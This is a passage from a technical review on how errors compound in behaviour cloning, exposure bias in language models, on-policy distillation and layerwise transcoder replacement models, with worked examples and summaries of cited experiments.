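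DAgger's advantage also depends on parameter sharing. With separate parameters, it can replace $R$ in the bound by the recoverability $u$. With shared parameters, no method beats a loss of order $H/n$ on every task, even if it can query the expert and $u$ is only 1. This is a worst-case result, and Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task on which DAgger does much better than offline learning. The expert's first action is very hard to learn, but the second step offers a simple way to correct any mistake in it. DAgger learns the correction from a few runs, while an offline learner has to learn the hard first action.

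If the expert is stochastic, the dependence is quadratic again. The loss shrinks only like $R\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, so with up to one unit of reward per step, the learner needs on the order of $H^2$ demonstrations to keep the loss below a fixed amount. On the order of $H$ demonstrations is enough if no single action raises or lowers the expected total reward by more than a constant.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory at horizons from 50 to 500 on Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, and on the Atari game Beamrider. They rescaled the rewards so the expert's average total was 1 at every horizon. As the horizon grew, the lost reward hardly changed on Walker2d and fell slightly on Beamrider, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples.

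In the language experiment, by contrast, the clone failed more often on longer sequences. The expert was a small transformer that learned to close sequences of three kinds of brackets in the right order, and the clone was a second transformer that learned from its output. Foster and colleagues attribute the failures to the expert, which has to be more complex to handle longer sequences, and they found that the norms of its weight matrices grew with $H$. A toy driving game showed the same pattern more weakly. The explanation is plausible, but weight norms are a rough proxy for complexity, and the experiment cannot cleanly separate the effect of a harder task from that of compounding error.

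Every clone in these experiments had the same architecture as its expert, so an exact copy was always possible. That is a reasonable way to test the theorem, but most surrogates can't copy their target exactly, and the experiments don't test that case.

### When no exact copy exists

A learner is often too small or too poorly informed to represent its expert. For example, a compact language model may learn from a much larger one, or a driving policy may lack something the human driver could see. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best policy in the class errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ per step, a learner that minimises the number of errors can lose on the order of $RH\varepsilon$, which is the old quadratic law when $R=H$.

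For misspecified classes, the natural question is how much worse the learner does than the best model available to it. Let $P_\pi$ be the distribution over runs under policy $\pi$. The *approximation factor* is the number $C$ in a guarantee of the form

$$h^2(P,Q)\le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}h^2(P,P_\pi)+\text{a term that vanishes with more data}.$$

With $C=1$, a learner with unlimited data would match the best model in the class. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that for the log loss $C$ can be of order $H$, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Their matching upper bound is of order $H\log W/\delta$, where $W$ is the largest ratio of the target's probability for a token to a model's. If nothing limits $W$, $C$ can be infinite. A learner with access to the target's probabilities, which a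 small model trained on a large one often has, avoids the dependence on $W$ by mixing a little of them into the loss, but the factor of $H$ remains.

$C$ multiplies a squared distance, so the lost reward grows only with $\sqrt{C}$. At $H=100$, a factor of order $H$ therefore allows roughly ten times the loss.

### A rare context that spoils the common one

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A model with a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1 reads a context and writes $H$ binary tokens.

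- In the common context, the true tokens are fair coin flips, and the model writes a 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta/\sqrt{H})$.
- In the rare context, which has probability $1/H$, the true tokens are all 1s, and the model writes a 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta)$.

At $\theta=0$ the model is perfect in the common context and fails only in the rare one. Its squared Hellinger distance from the truth is about $2/H$, which is essentially the minimum over all $\theta$.

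Maximum likelihood nevertheless picks $\theta=1$. With $H=100$, raising $\theta$ from 0 to 1 lowers the log loss on every rare sequence by 38 units, because the reduction recurs at each of the 100 tokens. This lowers the average loss over all sequences by 0.38, while the change raises the loss on a common sequence by only about 0.12. More data would not alter the choice, since these figures are already exact averages.

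The error is now in the common context, where each token is a 1 with probability 0.525. The difference is hard to detect in one token but shows up over a hundred. At least 52 ones appear in 58% of the model's common sequences, compared with 38% of the true common sequences. The squared Hellinger distance rises from 0.020 to 0.081, a factor of 4. The same calculation gives a factor of 32 at $H=1{,}000$ and 309 at $H=10{,}000$. This can happen under log loss because the penalty for an improbable sequence keeps growing with length, whereas a context of probability $1/H$ can add at most $2/H$ to the squared Hellinger distance.

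This growth involves no covariate shift. Once the context is fixed, the tokens are independent, so what the model has already written doesn't affect what it should write next or how well it predicts it. The model performs equally badly after true prefixes and after its own. DAgger could not help, because the learner's own states are no different from the recorded ones. An error that grows with sequence length is therefore not enough to show that a model's earlier mistakes are making its later predictions worse.

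### What a better learner could do

The data contain the information needed to avoid this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a method from statistics, the $\rho$-estimator, achieves a constant approximation factor. It compares candidate models in pairs using a bounded function of their likelihood ratio, so no single sequence can dominate the comparison. But it has to find the model that does best in its worst comparison with any other, which is impractical for large classes of models.

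Jiang and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that is *proper*, meaning that it returns a model from the class, and has an approximation factor of order $\min\{d,\sqrt{H}\}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. It applies to models of binary sequences whose next-token log-odds are a linear function of known features, with bounded parameters and features.

The algorithm reduces the weight of sequences with unusually large gradients, so that a few odd ones cannot drag the parameters away. It then adds back a small multiple $\tau$ of the ordinary gradient. If the sequences that the best model cannot explain have total probability $\alpha$, the remaining error is of order

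$$\frac{\alpha}{\tau}+\tau H\alpha .$$

This is smallest at $\tau=1/\sqrt{H}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{H}\,\alpha$. In the one-parameter example, $d=1$ and the algorithm's error is again of order $1/H$.

Jiang and colleagues prove that no efficient proper learner can improve on order $\sqrt{H}$ across all numbers of parameters, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, which few computer scientists believe. This limit does not apply to learners that may return something outside the model class. Rohatgi and colleagues have such a method for binary tokens. It achieves a factor of about $H/K$ for any constant $K$, but the computation required rises steeply with $K$.

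Learners that build a model one position at a time face a stricter limit. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a class with separate parameters at each position and a learner that must fix its rule for each position before it sees how the target behaves later on. For some targets, any such learner has a squared error at least of order $H$ times the best model's, even if it knows the target's behaviour up to that position exactly. The result covers forward training, so training on the learner's own states does not avoid the limit. The construction is extreme, though, because the best model's squared error is only $2^{-H}$, and $H$ times that is still negligible. It is not known whether the same limit holds for errors large enough to matter.

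### Does the growth depend on the yardstick?

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the factor of $H$ is a product of the metric. They measure error by the KL divergence between the true and learned distributions over whole sequences. KL divergence splits exactly into a sum of one-step divergences on true prefixes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim P}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

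Log-loss training minimises this quantity, so with enough data it comes close to the best model in the class. If the target's token probabilities never exceed a model's by more than a fixed factor, the approximation factor is a constant. The horizon $H$ instead affects the estimation error, which comes from limited data and is of order $H\log|\Pi_0|/n$ when the same rule from a class $\Pi_0$ is used at every step. Using a separate rule for each step adds only a factor logarithmic in $H$. Xu and colleagues also prove that some growth of order $H$ in the estimation error is unavoidable. They still consider this an improvement, because more data can shrink an estimation error but not an approximation error.

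The rare-context example weakens that argument. Every $\theta$ has a KL divergence of at least 0.31 from the truth, however large $H$ is, because the rare context alone contributes that much. At $H=100$, $\theta=1$ has a divergence of 0.44 and $\theta=0$ has 0.69, so likelihood fitting finds the best model by this measure. But for a reward between 0 and 1, $\theta=1$ can lose about 0.2, while $\theta=0$ never loses more than 0.01. The approximation factor stays constant here because the benchmark is poor.

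A developer who cares most about rare contexts might still prefer $\theta=1$, which predicts 73% of the rare tokens correctly instead of 50%, although the model would still almost never write a whole rare sequence without a mistake. Both measures are valid, but when rewards are bounded, the squared Hellinger distance comes closer to what the user loses.

### Continuous outputs

All these results compare probabilities of exact outputs, which makes sense for tokens or button presses but not for a steering angle. If an expert always steers at 10 degrees and a learner always steers at 10.001, the learner is an excellent copy, yet the squared Hellinger distance between their output distributions is 2, the maximum. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a continuous function to within an error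 of order $1/n$ from $n$ noise-free examples and still almost never match it exactly. In that case, Foster and colleagues' guarantee still holds but gives no useful bound.

Simchowitz and colleagues measured error by distance instead of exact agreement and looked for tasks that ought to be easy. In these tasks, the expert is smooth and deterministic. The system is *exponentially stable*, both on its own and under the expert's control, meaning that the effect of any disturbance shrinks at least as fast as $C\rho^t$ after $t$ steps, for some $\rho<1$. The learner sees only the demonstrations and does not know how the system responds to actions.

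Even so, they prove that errors can grow exponentially. Let $\epsilon_n$ be an error that a learner can achieve on the expert's states from $n$ demonstrations. Some learning algorithm reaches order $\epsilon_n$ on every task in their family. But for any algorithm that returns a smooth policy, either deterministic or with noise that does not depend on the state, the family contains a task on which the cost in use exceeds the expert's by at least

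$$C_2\min\left\{1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

The constants $L$ and $M$ limit how sharply the policy and its slope can change, and $C_2$ depends only on the chosen rate $\epsilon_n$. For $H = 100$ steps, $1.05^H$ is about 130. The theorem applies no matter how the learner uses the demonstrations, so a better loss function does not help.

The proof builds on two systems that look identical in the recordings. Each has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the expert always keeps $x$ at zero. With one choice of constants, $x$ changes as follows once the learner has copied the expert's response to $y$:

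$$x_{t+1}=(1.5+r)\,x_t\quad\text{or}\quad x_{t+1}=(-0.875+r)\,x_t ,$$

depending on which system is the real one. The number $r$ is the learner's own reaction to $x$. In the first system the expert would use $r=-1.5$ and in the second $r=0.875$, which cancels any deviation at once. But $x$ is always zero in the recordings, so they contain no information about $r$. The learner has to guess. Its safest choice is $r=-0.3125$, which multiplies a deviation by 1.1875 in size at every step in both systems, or by about 5,400 after 50 steps.

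Both systems would be stable without a controller. The first relies on $y$ to pull $x$ back, but the expert's response to $y$ removes that pull. The expert replaces it with a correction that never appears in the data. A learner that faithfully copies the recorded behaviour therefore removes the pull without reliably replacing it.

In simulations of this construction, the learned policies performed worse in use as training went on, even though their validation loss fell. Random actions did better over long runs than every learned policy because they left the system's own stability intact. The task is designed to be hard, and there is no evidence that most control problems resemble it. Foster and colleagues' Walker2d clones also had continuous actions, but their losses did not grow with the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues show that stability and low training error do not rule out exponential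 error growth, but they do not show that such growth is common.

### Why chunking and broader data help

In *action chunking*, a policy observes the state once, plans several actions and carries them all out before observing again. Suppose a deviation shrinks by a tenth at each step when the system is left alone, but triples each time the policy reacts to a new observation. If the policy observes the state at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of $3\times0.9=2.7$ each time. If it observes the state only every 20 steps, the deviation is multiplied by $3\times0.9^{20}\approx0.36$ over each chunk and dies out. In this example, deviations die out with any chunk of 11 steps or more.

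*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* formalizes this intuition as a theorem. If the system is stable on its own and the learner's plan would be stable in the dynamics it implicitly assumes, a long enough chunk of actions keeps the squared deviation during deployment within a constant multiple of the squared error on the expert's states, for any horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The robot must carry out the chunk without reacting to new observations, as well as plan it in advance. On a simulated tool-hanging task, success rates rose sharply when the robot carried out slightly longer chunks, while plan length mattered less.

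Chunking fails if the system is unstable, because deviations then grow between observations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors in such systems grow as $2^H$ for every algorithm and every kind of policy if the state has enough dimensions, so only different data can help.

If the recorded states are spread smoothly in all directions around the expert's path, and the expert corrects deviations, the loss in use is at most proportional to $H$ times a measure of training error. In the two-system example, a few recordings where $x$ is nonzero would show whether the expert reacts with $-1.5$ or $0.875$. Adding noise during demonstrations produces such recordings. The study of chunking found that noise of equal size in every direction was enough, in theory and on simulated running tasks. Laskey and colleagues had earlier found that such noise worked badly. The results may differ because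 the newer method keeps some demonstrations free of noise.

### Which assumptions the surrogates meet

| Learner | Exact copy in its class? | Same parameters at every step? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model writing text | No | Yes | Discrete tokens |
| World model | Very unlikely | Usually | Often continuous, such as images |
| Replacement model | No, by design | No | Continuous vectors |

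Language models come closest to the favourable case because they train on the log loss, share parameters across positions and choose among discrete tokens. But they still cannot represent the source of human text exactly, and that source is stochastic. If their output gets worse as it gets longer, misspecification could therefore be the cause, with or without exposure bias.

World models share parameters across time but often predict continuous images, so the guarantees based on exact agreement do not apply to them. The argument for chunking does not carry over directly either. When a robot carries out a chunk of actions without new observations, the physical system may still damp its errors. When a world model runs on its own predictions, any damping has to come from the model.

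These theorems apply poorly to reward models and monitors. None of the three theories includes optimisation feedback, which shifts a reward model's inputs. A monitor that triggers retries forms a sequence, but usually a short one.

Replacement models meet none of the conditions for horizon-free error growth if layers are treated as time steps. They are misspecified because a sparse transcoder cannot reproduce a dense MLP exactly, an error researchers accept in exchange for legibility. Their outputs are also continuous vectors, and each layer has its own weights. Rohatgi and colleagues' result on learners that build a model one position at a time is perhaps the closest match to this case, since per-layer training also fits each surrogate to its own target.

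This is only an analogy. Rohatgi and colleagues, like Jiang and colleagues, analyse probability distributions over discrete sequences, while a transcoder outputs a single vector. The lower bounds are also for tasks built to be difficult, and no one has shown that the layers of a language model resemble those tasks.

The horizon is also much shorter. Across 18 layers, an early error would grow 2.4-fold at 5% per layer, and 22-fold at the factor of 1.1875 per layer from the two-system example. Either increase could matter, but only measurements can show whether real layers amplify or damp errors.

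Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem also requires that the learner does not know how the system responds. A learner that knew this could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable, though finding one might take a great deal of computation. Researchers who build a replacement model do have this knowledge, because they have every weight of the original network and can inject an error at any layer and compute its effect on all the later ones.

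## Exposure bias in language models

A language model learns from text that people wrote, then continues text that it wrote itself. *Exposure bias* is the loss in quality that this switch is said to cause. Researchers have disputed its size since 2015.

### Teacher forcing and free running

Suppose a training text reads "The cat sat on the mat". The model receives "The" and gives every possible next token a probability, and training raises the probability of "cat". The model then receives "The cat", and training raises the probability of "sat". The next input is "The cat sat", even if the model rated "slept" higher. This is *teacher forcing*. When the model generates text, there is no correct text to supply, so it receives its own output, which is called *free running*. If it draws "slept" after "The cat", its next input is "The cat slept", and it continues from that text.

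Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, show that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning. The state is the prefix $w_{<t}$, meaning all the tokens so far. The action is the next token $w_t$, and the environment does nothing except append it to the prefix. The expert is whoever wrote the text. If $P$ is the distribution of human texts, cloning with the log loss minimises

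$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\pi(w_t\mid w_{<t})\right],$$

which is also the usual training loss of a language model.

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues that training uses correct prefixes because maximum likelihood on whole texts requires them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, add that the maximum likelihood loss is smallest when the texts the model writes in free running have exactly the distribution $P$. A model that fitted human text perfectly would have no exposure bias, so any harm must come from an imperfect fit. Schmidt treats exposure bias as a failure to generalise.

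### Three premises

The usual argument is that a language model predicts less well after its own prefixes, because they differ from human ones, and that the resulting errors accumulate as the text gets longer. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) helped popularize this argument.

Each premise could be true without the next. A model might write odd prefixes but still predict well after them, or its predictions might get slightly worse by an amount that stays the same at any length. Almost nobody disputes the first premise, since no model fits human text exactly. Testing the other two requires comparing the model's predictions after human prefixes with its predictions after its own. As the rare-context example showed, it isn't enough to find that long texts are worse than short ones.

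### Two measurements that disagree

He et al. trained a 16-layer transformer on a large set of Wikipedia articles and gave it 20-token openings. They extended each opening by 20 to 60 tokens, either from the real article or from the model's own output, and let the model write the next 20. If exposure bias were serious, the continuation should be clearly better after the real text. Automatic scores for quality and diversity differed by about 1% at most, and the gap changed little or not at all as the prefix got longer. Human raters gave the continuations 3.61 out of 5 after 60 real tokens and 3.59 after 60 generated ones. They found the continuations about 3% less consistent with generated prefixes than with real ones, which is hard to interpret because the generated prefixes were themselves less coherent.

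Scores like these can miss text that is fluent but doesn't fit its prefix. In a second test, He and colleagues used one trained model as the ground truth, which gave them the correct next-token probabilities after any prefix, and trained a smaller model on its output. The smaller model's error was at most 3% larger after its own prefixes than after the true ones, again with no upward trend. Shuffling the words of the true prefixes raised the error by almost 90%, so the test could detect a bad prefix. The harm a shuffled prefix did to the model's text also shrank as the model wrote more.

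Arora and colleagues found accumulation. Their learner was the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and their expert was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia collection. The learner continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens to a length of up to 512. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be its average loss per token on human prefixes up to length $l$, and $R_l$ its total loss on its own prefixes. The excess error is

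$$\frac{R_l-l\,\varepsilon_l}{l\,\varepsilon_l},$$

which is zero if the model predicts equally well after its own text. The excess grew almost in proportion to length. It came to 39% with ordinary sampling and 61% with greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token.

If the excess grows in proportion to $l$, the total loss contains a term in $l^2$, and Arora and colleagues describe the growth as near-quadratic. This is correct about the shape of the curve but suggests a larger effect than they measured. Ross and Bagnell's bound would allow the total over 512 tokens to reach 512 times the loss without accumulation, whereas the measured total was about 1.4 times. Their bound also assumes that the loss at each step is bounded, which log loss is not, so the experiment is evidence about GPT-2 more than a test of the theorem.

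The excess error and He and colleagues' second test have nearly the same form, yet the first gave 39% and the second 3%. Length accounts for much of the gap. If the excess rose steadily from zero and averaged 39% over 512 tokens, it would be only about 9% at the sixtieth token. He and colleagues also used distances with an upper limit, while a few very bad prefixes can dominate an average log loss. Finally, GPT-2 was trained on web pages, but the model used to evaluate it was tuned on Wikipedia, so some of the measured error may come from GPT-2 returning to the style of web pages.

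The greedy figure also includes the effect of the decoding method. Greedy text is not a sample from the model's distribution, so its prefixes would look unusual even if the model were exact. It was also much more repetitive, scoring 0.90 on a measure of repeated four-token phrases, compared with 0.19 for sampled text and 0.03 for human text.

Together, the two studies support the second premise for small models of that period, though the effect was modest with ordinary sampling. The third premise seems to hold over hundreds of tokens but is hard to see over dozens. Open-loop tests could not have settled this. Perplexity, the standard score for a language model on human text, had a correlation across text lengths of 0.9997 with GPT-2's loss per token on human prefixes, but only 0.40 with its loss per token on prefixes it had generated itself.

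### What $(1-e)^n$ assumes

A simpler argument that errors accumulate requires no experiment. If a model makes a mistake at each step independently with probability $e$, an answer of $n$ steps is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At $e=0.01$, that is 37% for a hundred steps and 0.004% for a thousand. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument's assumptions to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

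A product of this kind is always valid if each step has its own error rate. Let $e_t$ be the probability of a mistake at step $t$ given that there has been none before. Then

$$\Pr(\text{no mistake in }n\text{ steps})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t).$$

The popular version assumes that steps are independent and that every $e_t$ equals the average error rate. Real mistakes cluster because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and errs at 2% of steps on the other half. The average rate is still 1%, but 57% of hundred-step answers are correct, compared with the 37% given by the formula. At a thousand steps, 50% are correct, more than ten thousand times what the formula gives.

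The formula also leaves no room for recovery after the first mistake. That is reasonable for a sum that nobody checks, but less reasonable for a program that the model can test and repair. With repair, mistakes can die out, as deviations do in a damped system. Suppose a correct state becomes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, and the model repairs a wrong state with probability 0.2. The probability of being in a correct state then settles at $0.2/(0.2+0.01)$, or about 95%, however long the task is.

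Exposure bias does not affect $(1-e)^n$, the probability that a model generates $n$ tokens without a mistake if each token is wrong with probability $e$. Every prefix is correct until the first mistake, and after it the answer has already failed. Whether a model copes badly with its own mistakes matters only for tasks in which an answer can still be corrected, and the formula does not cover those tasks.

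Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. If a model makes a mistake with probability $e$ at each step, it has a 50% chance of completing $\ln 0.5/\ln(1-e)$ steps without one, which is 69 steps at $e=0.01$ and 693 at $e=0.001$. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

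### Errors in the context

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to a set of common words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

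The error rate rose from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later answers wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers increased, an effect they call *self-conditioning*, and larger models were no less susceptible to it.

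This effect resembles exposure bias, but the cause may be different. In exposure bias, a model makes errors because its input is unfamiliar. A conversation full of wrong sums is also good evidence that the next sum will be wrong, and a model trained to predict likely text should use that evidence. A perfect predictor of human text might do the same. If this is the cause, better teacher forcing would not help, which fits the finding that increasing model size didn't help.

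The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning had trained these models on their own attempts and rewarded success, which may weaken the tendency to continue patterns in their context. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn started relatively fresh. Deleting the earlier history also helped models without reasoning, but prompting them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and both may be right.

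In a much longer test, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, had models write roughly 100,000 tokens and periodically checked how well they still predicted unseen human text. With fixed weights, that ability hardly changed. The test covered only models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters and provides little evidence about the quality of what they wrote, but it shows no general collapse from reading their own output.

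The result changed when the models also trained on each passage they wrote. Compared with models that only read their own text, their log loss on human text rose by 3.0 at the smallest size, 6.0 at the middle size and 0.4 at the largest. At the two smaller sizes, Luo and colleagues then had a frozen copy write the passages while a separate model trained on them. This removed over 98% of the increase, even though the training text was still machine-written. The increase at these sizes therefore came almost entirely from the loop, in which each update changed the text used for the next one.

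### Coding agents drift from their experts

Agent tasks have longer horizons than most chat answers. In *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 real software bugs, an agent may take dozens of turns to search files, edit code and run tests, and its input at each turn includes everything it has done so far. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) compared two student models with the expert they learned from, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted ten similar problems 50 times. The researchers converted the history at every turn into a vector of 4,096 numbers and measured the distance between the students' vectors and the expert's.

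The distance dipped slightly over the first ten turns, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed close together throughout. This is direct evidence for the first premise, but training experiments would be needed to show whether the mismatch makes the students perform worse. Two good programmers would also leave different histories, and because every history contains all the earlier turns, one early difference remains in all the later vectors. Each distance was also computed from groups of only ten runs, which is few for vectors of that size.

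### Who writes the prefix, and who corrects it

Remedies for exposure bias have the student generate some or all of the training prefixes. They differ mainly in where the target comes from once a prefix differs from the original text.

| Method | Who writes the prefix | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | A person or a stronger model | Next token of the same text |
| Scheduled sampling | A mixture of the original text and the student | Next token of the original text |
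| On-policy expert corrections | The student, then an expert | What the expert does after taking over |
| On-policy distillation | The student | A teacher's probabilities for the next token |

*Scheduled sampling*, a method from Bengio and colleagues, keeps the true token at each position in the prefix with probability $p$ and otherwise replaces it with a token drawn from the model. Training starts at $p=1$, which is teacher forcing, and lowers $p$ over time. The method contributed to a winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning contest.

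Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling trains models toward the wrong distribution. Suppose the training texts are "New York" and "Los Angeles", equally often. When the model's own sample replaces the first word, the model may see "Los" while the target is still "York". If the true word is kept with probability $p=0.5$, the best model therefore follows "New" with "York" 75% of the time and "Angeles" 25% of the time, so a quarter of its output is nonsense even with unlimited data. As $p$ approaches zero, the best model ignores the first word, which Huszár compares to a counter that tracks only the position in the sentence.

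Huszár guessed that, in the contest, training had stopped before it reached this bad optimum. *Professor Forcing* (2016) accepts his objection but points out that scheduled sampling did make generated sequences more robust, so there was probably a problem to fix. Huszár himself blamed the way the likelihood objective handles misspecification, rather than exposure bias. It makes a model that is too simple to fit every kind of text cover them all, and also give probability to text in between that no person would write.

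DAgger avoids Huszár's problem because an expert supplies a new answer for each state the learner reaches. Lauffer and colleagues adapt this idea to agents with *on-policy expert corrections*. The student starts fixing a bug, and at a random point in the first 30 turns the expert takes over and finishes. They keep the run only if the final program passes its tests, and they train the student only on the expert's part. Each training example therefore shows a competent recovery from the student's own false starts. DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over, because the expert's actions produce the states after the switch.

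A student with 32 billion parameters, trained on about 3,000 runs, solved 40.0% of 500 bugs when a third of the runs were corrections, and 36.0% when the expert had done every run from the start. Each rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the difference is encouraging but not conclusive. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained on the student's part of each run, the rate fell to 31.8%, barely above the student's initial 31.2%. Training only on the student's own successful runs also made it much worse. As in Luo and colleagues' loop, training the model to reproduce its own output did harm, although including that output in the input seems to have helped.

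### On-policy distillation

In *distillation*, a small student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher. Off-policy distillation compares the two models' probabilities on text the teacher wrote. On-policy distillation uses text the student wrote, and the teacher scores every possible next token at each position. This resembles DAgger with an expert that can be queried without limit. Self-forcing is a related method for video models. Papers such as *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) still cite exposure bias as the reason to prefer on-policy distillation.

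Distillation methods that use different prefixes usually also use different losses. Off-policy methods tend to use the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)$, which penalises the student $\pi_S$ for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher $\pi_T$ favours. On-policy methods tend to use the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)$, which penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the prefixes and the loss separately in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. Their main experiments distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter one, on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions.

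The best on-policy setting answered 72% of the questions correctly and the best off-policy setting 73%. The choice of loss affected accuracy more than the source of the prefixes did. Forward KL gave between 71% and 73% with every source, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and worked better on the student's own text. The gradients explain part of this difference. Under forward KL, the gradient for each token's score is the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities, so its size never exceeds 1. Under reverse KL, the gradient contains the logarithm of their ratio, which can be very large when the student gives a token high probability and the teacher gives it almost none.

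On-policy data did help with harder problems. Students that had practised reaching a target number from three given numbers did 10 to 15% better with four if they had trained on their own text. This advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning, and the best final results came from students distilled off-policy. The answers were only around a hundred tokens long, so errors had little room to accumulate. On mathematics problems with answers of about 600 tokens, the best setting was on-policy, as one would expect from exposure bias, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each setting only once.

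Training on the start of an answer seems to matter most. In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026), a student trained on only the first 1,024 tokens of its answers scored 34.8% on a mathematics contest after 30 training steps, compared with 40.0% for training on whole answers. Training on later windows of the same length gave scores between 15.8% and 23.8%. Early mistakes may do the most damage because the rest of the answer depends on them. The teacher's guidance may also get worse once the student's answer is very different from anything the teacher would write.

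Studies of complete systems give mixed results. In *OSPD* (2026), which trains a model to stay in character in dialogue, replacing on-policy text with off-policy data hurt performance more than removing any other component. *Reward-Tilted On-Policy Distillation for Acoustic Grounding in Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports gains of 0.84 and 1.02 points over an off-policy version. But that version kept the reverse KL loss, which Piskorz and colleagues found worked badly on teacher text, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of on-policy training.

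In *X-AuT*, a speech-recognition study, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) removed layers from a recogniser's audio encoder and used a larger model to restore the accuracy of the resulting student. In the on-policy version, about a fifth of the training steps used transcripts that the student had generated. Its lowest error rate was 6.41%, clearly better than the 6.98% of plain off-policy training. But the on-policy steps also used an extra pass through the student and different loss settings, and an off-policy control with the same extras reached 6.23%. These were single runs, scored on 25 recordings from each of five test sets, so the order of the two best results could easily reverse. Without the matched control, the whole improvement over plain training would have looked like a benefit of on-policy data.

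## Replacement models: how errors build up across layers

Within one forward pass, a replacement model's horizon is its number of layers. Drift is easier to study across layers than in generated text, because researchers can run the original model on the same prompt and compare the two models at every layer.

### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A *per-layer transcoder* copies the MLP of one layer. Let $x^\ell$ be the vector that the MLP in layer $\ell$ reads from the residual stream, and $y^\ell$ the vector it adds to the stream. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, train such transcoders on the chess network Leela Chess Zero. They compute

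$$a^\ell=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell+b_{\text{enc}}^\ell\big),\qquad \hat y^\ell=W_{\text{dec}}^\ell a^\ell+b_{\text{dec}}^\ell .$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}^\ell$ turns the input into a long list of numbers, each the activation of one *feature*, and TopK sets all but the $K$ largest to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}^\ell$ gives every feature an output direction and adds up the directions of the active ones. Training makes $\hat y^\ell$ as close as possible to $y^\ell$.

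Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features read from one layer but write to that layer and all later ones:

$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\big),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so its cross-layer transcoder needs 153 decoder matrices, compared with 17 for a set of per-layer ones. Training minimises

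$$\sum_{\ell}\big\|\hat y^\ell-y^\ell\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^\ell\big).$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalises each active feature $i$ by an amount that levels off once the feature is strongly active. The constants $\lambda$ and $c$ set the strength and shape of the penalty.

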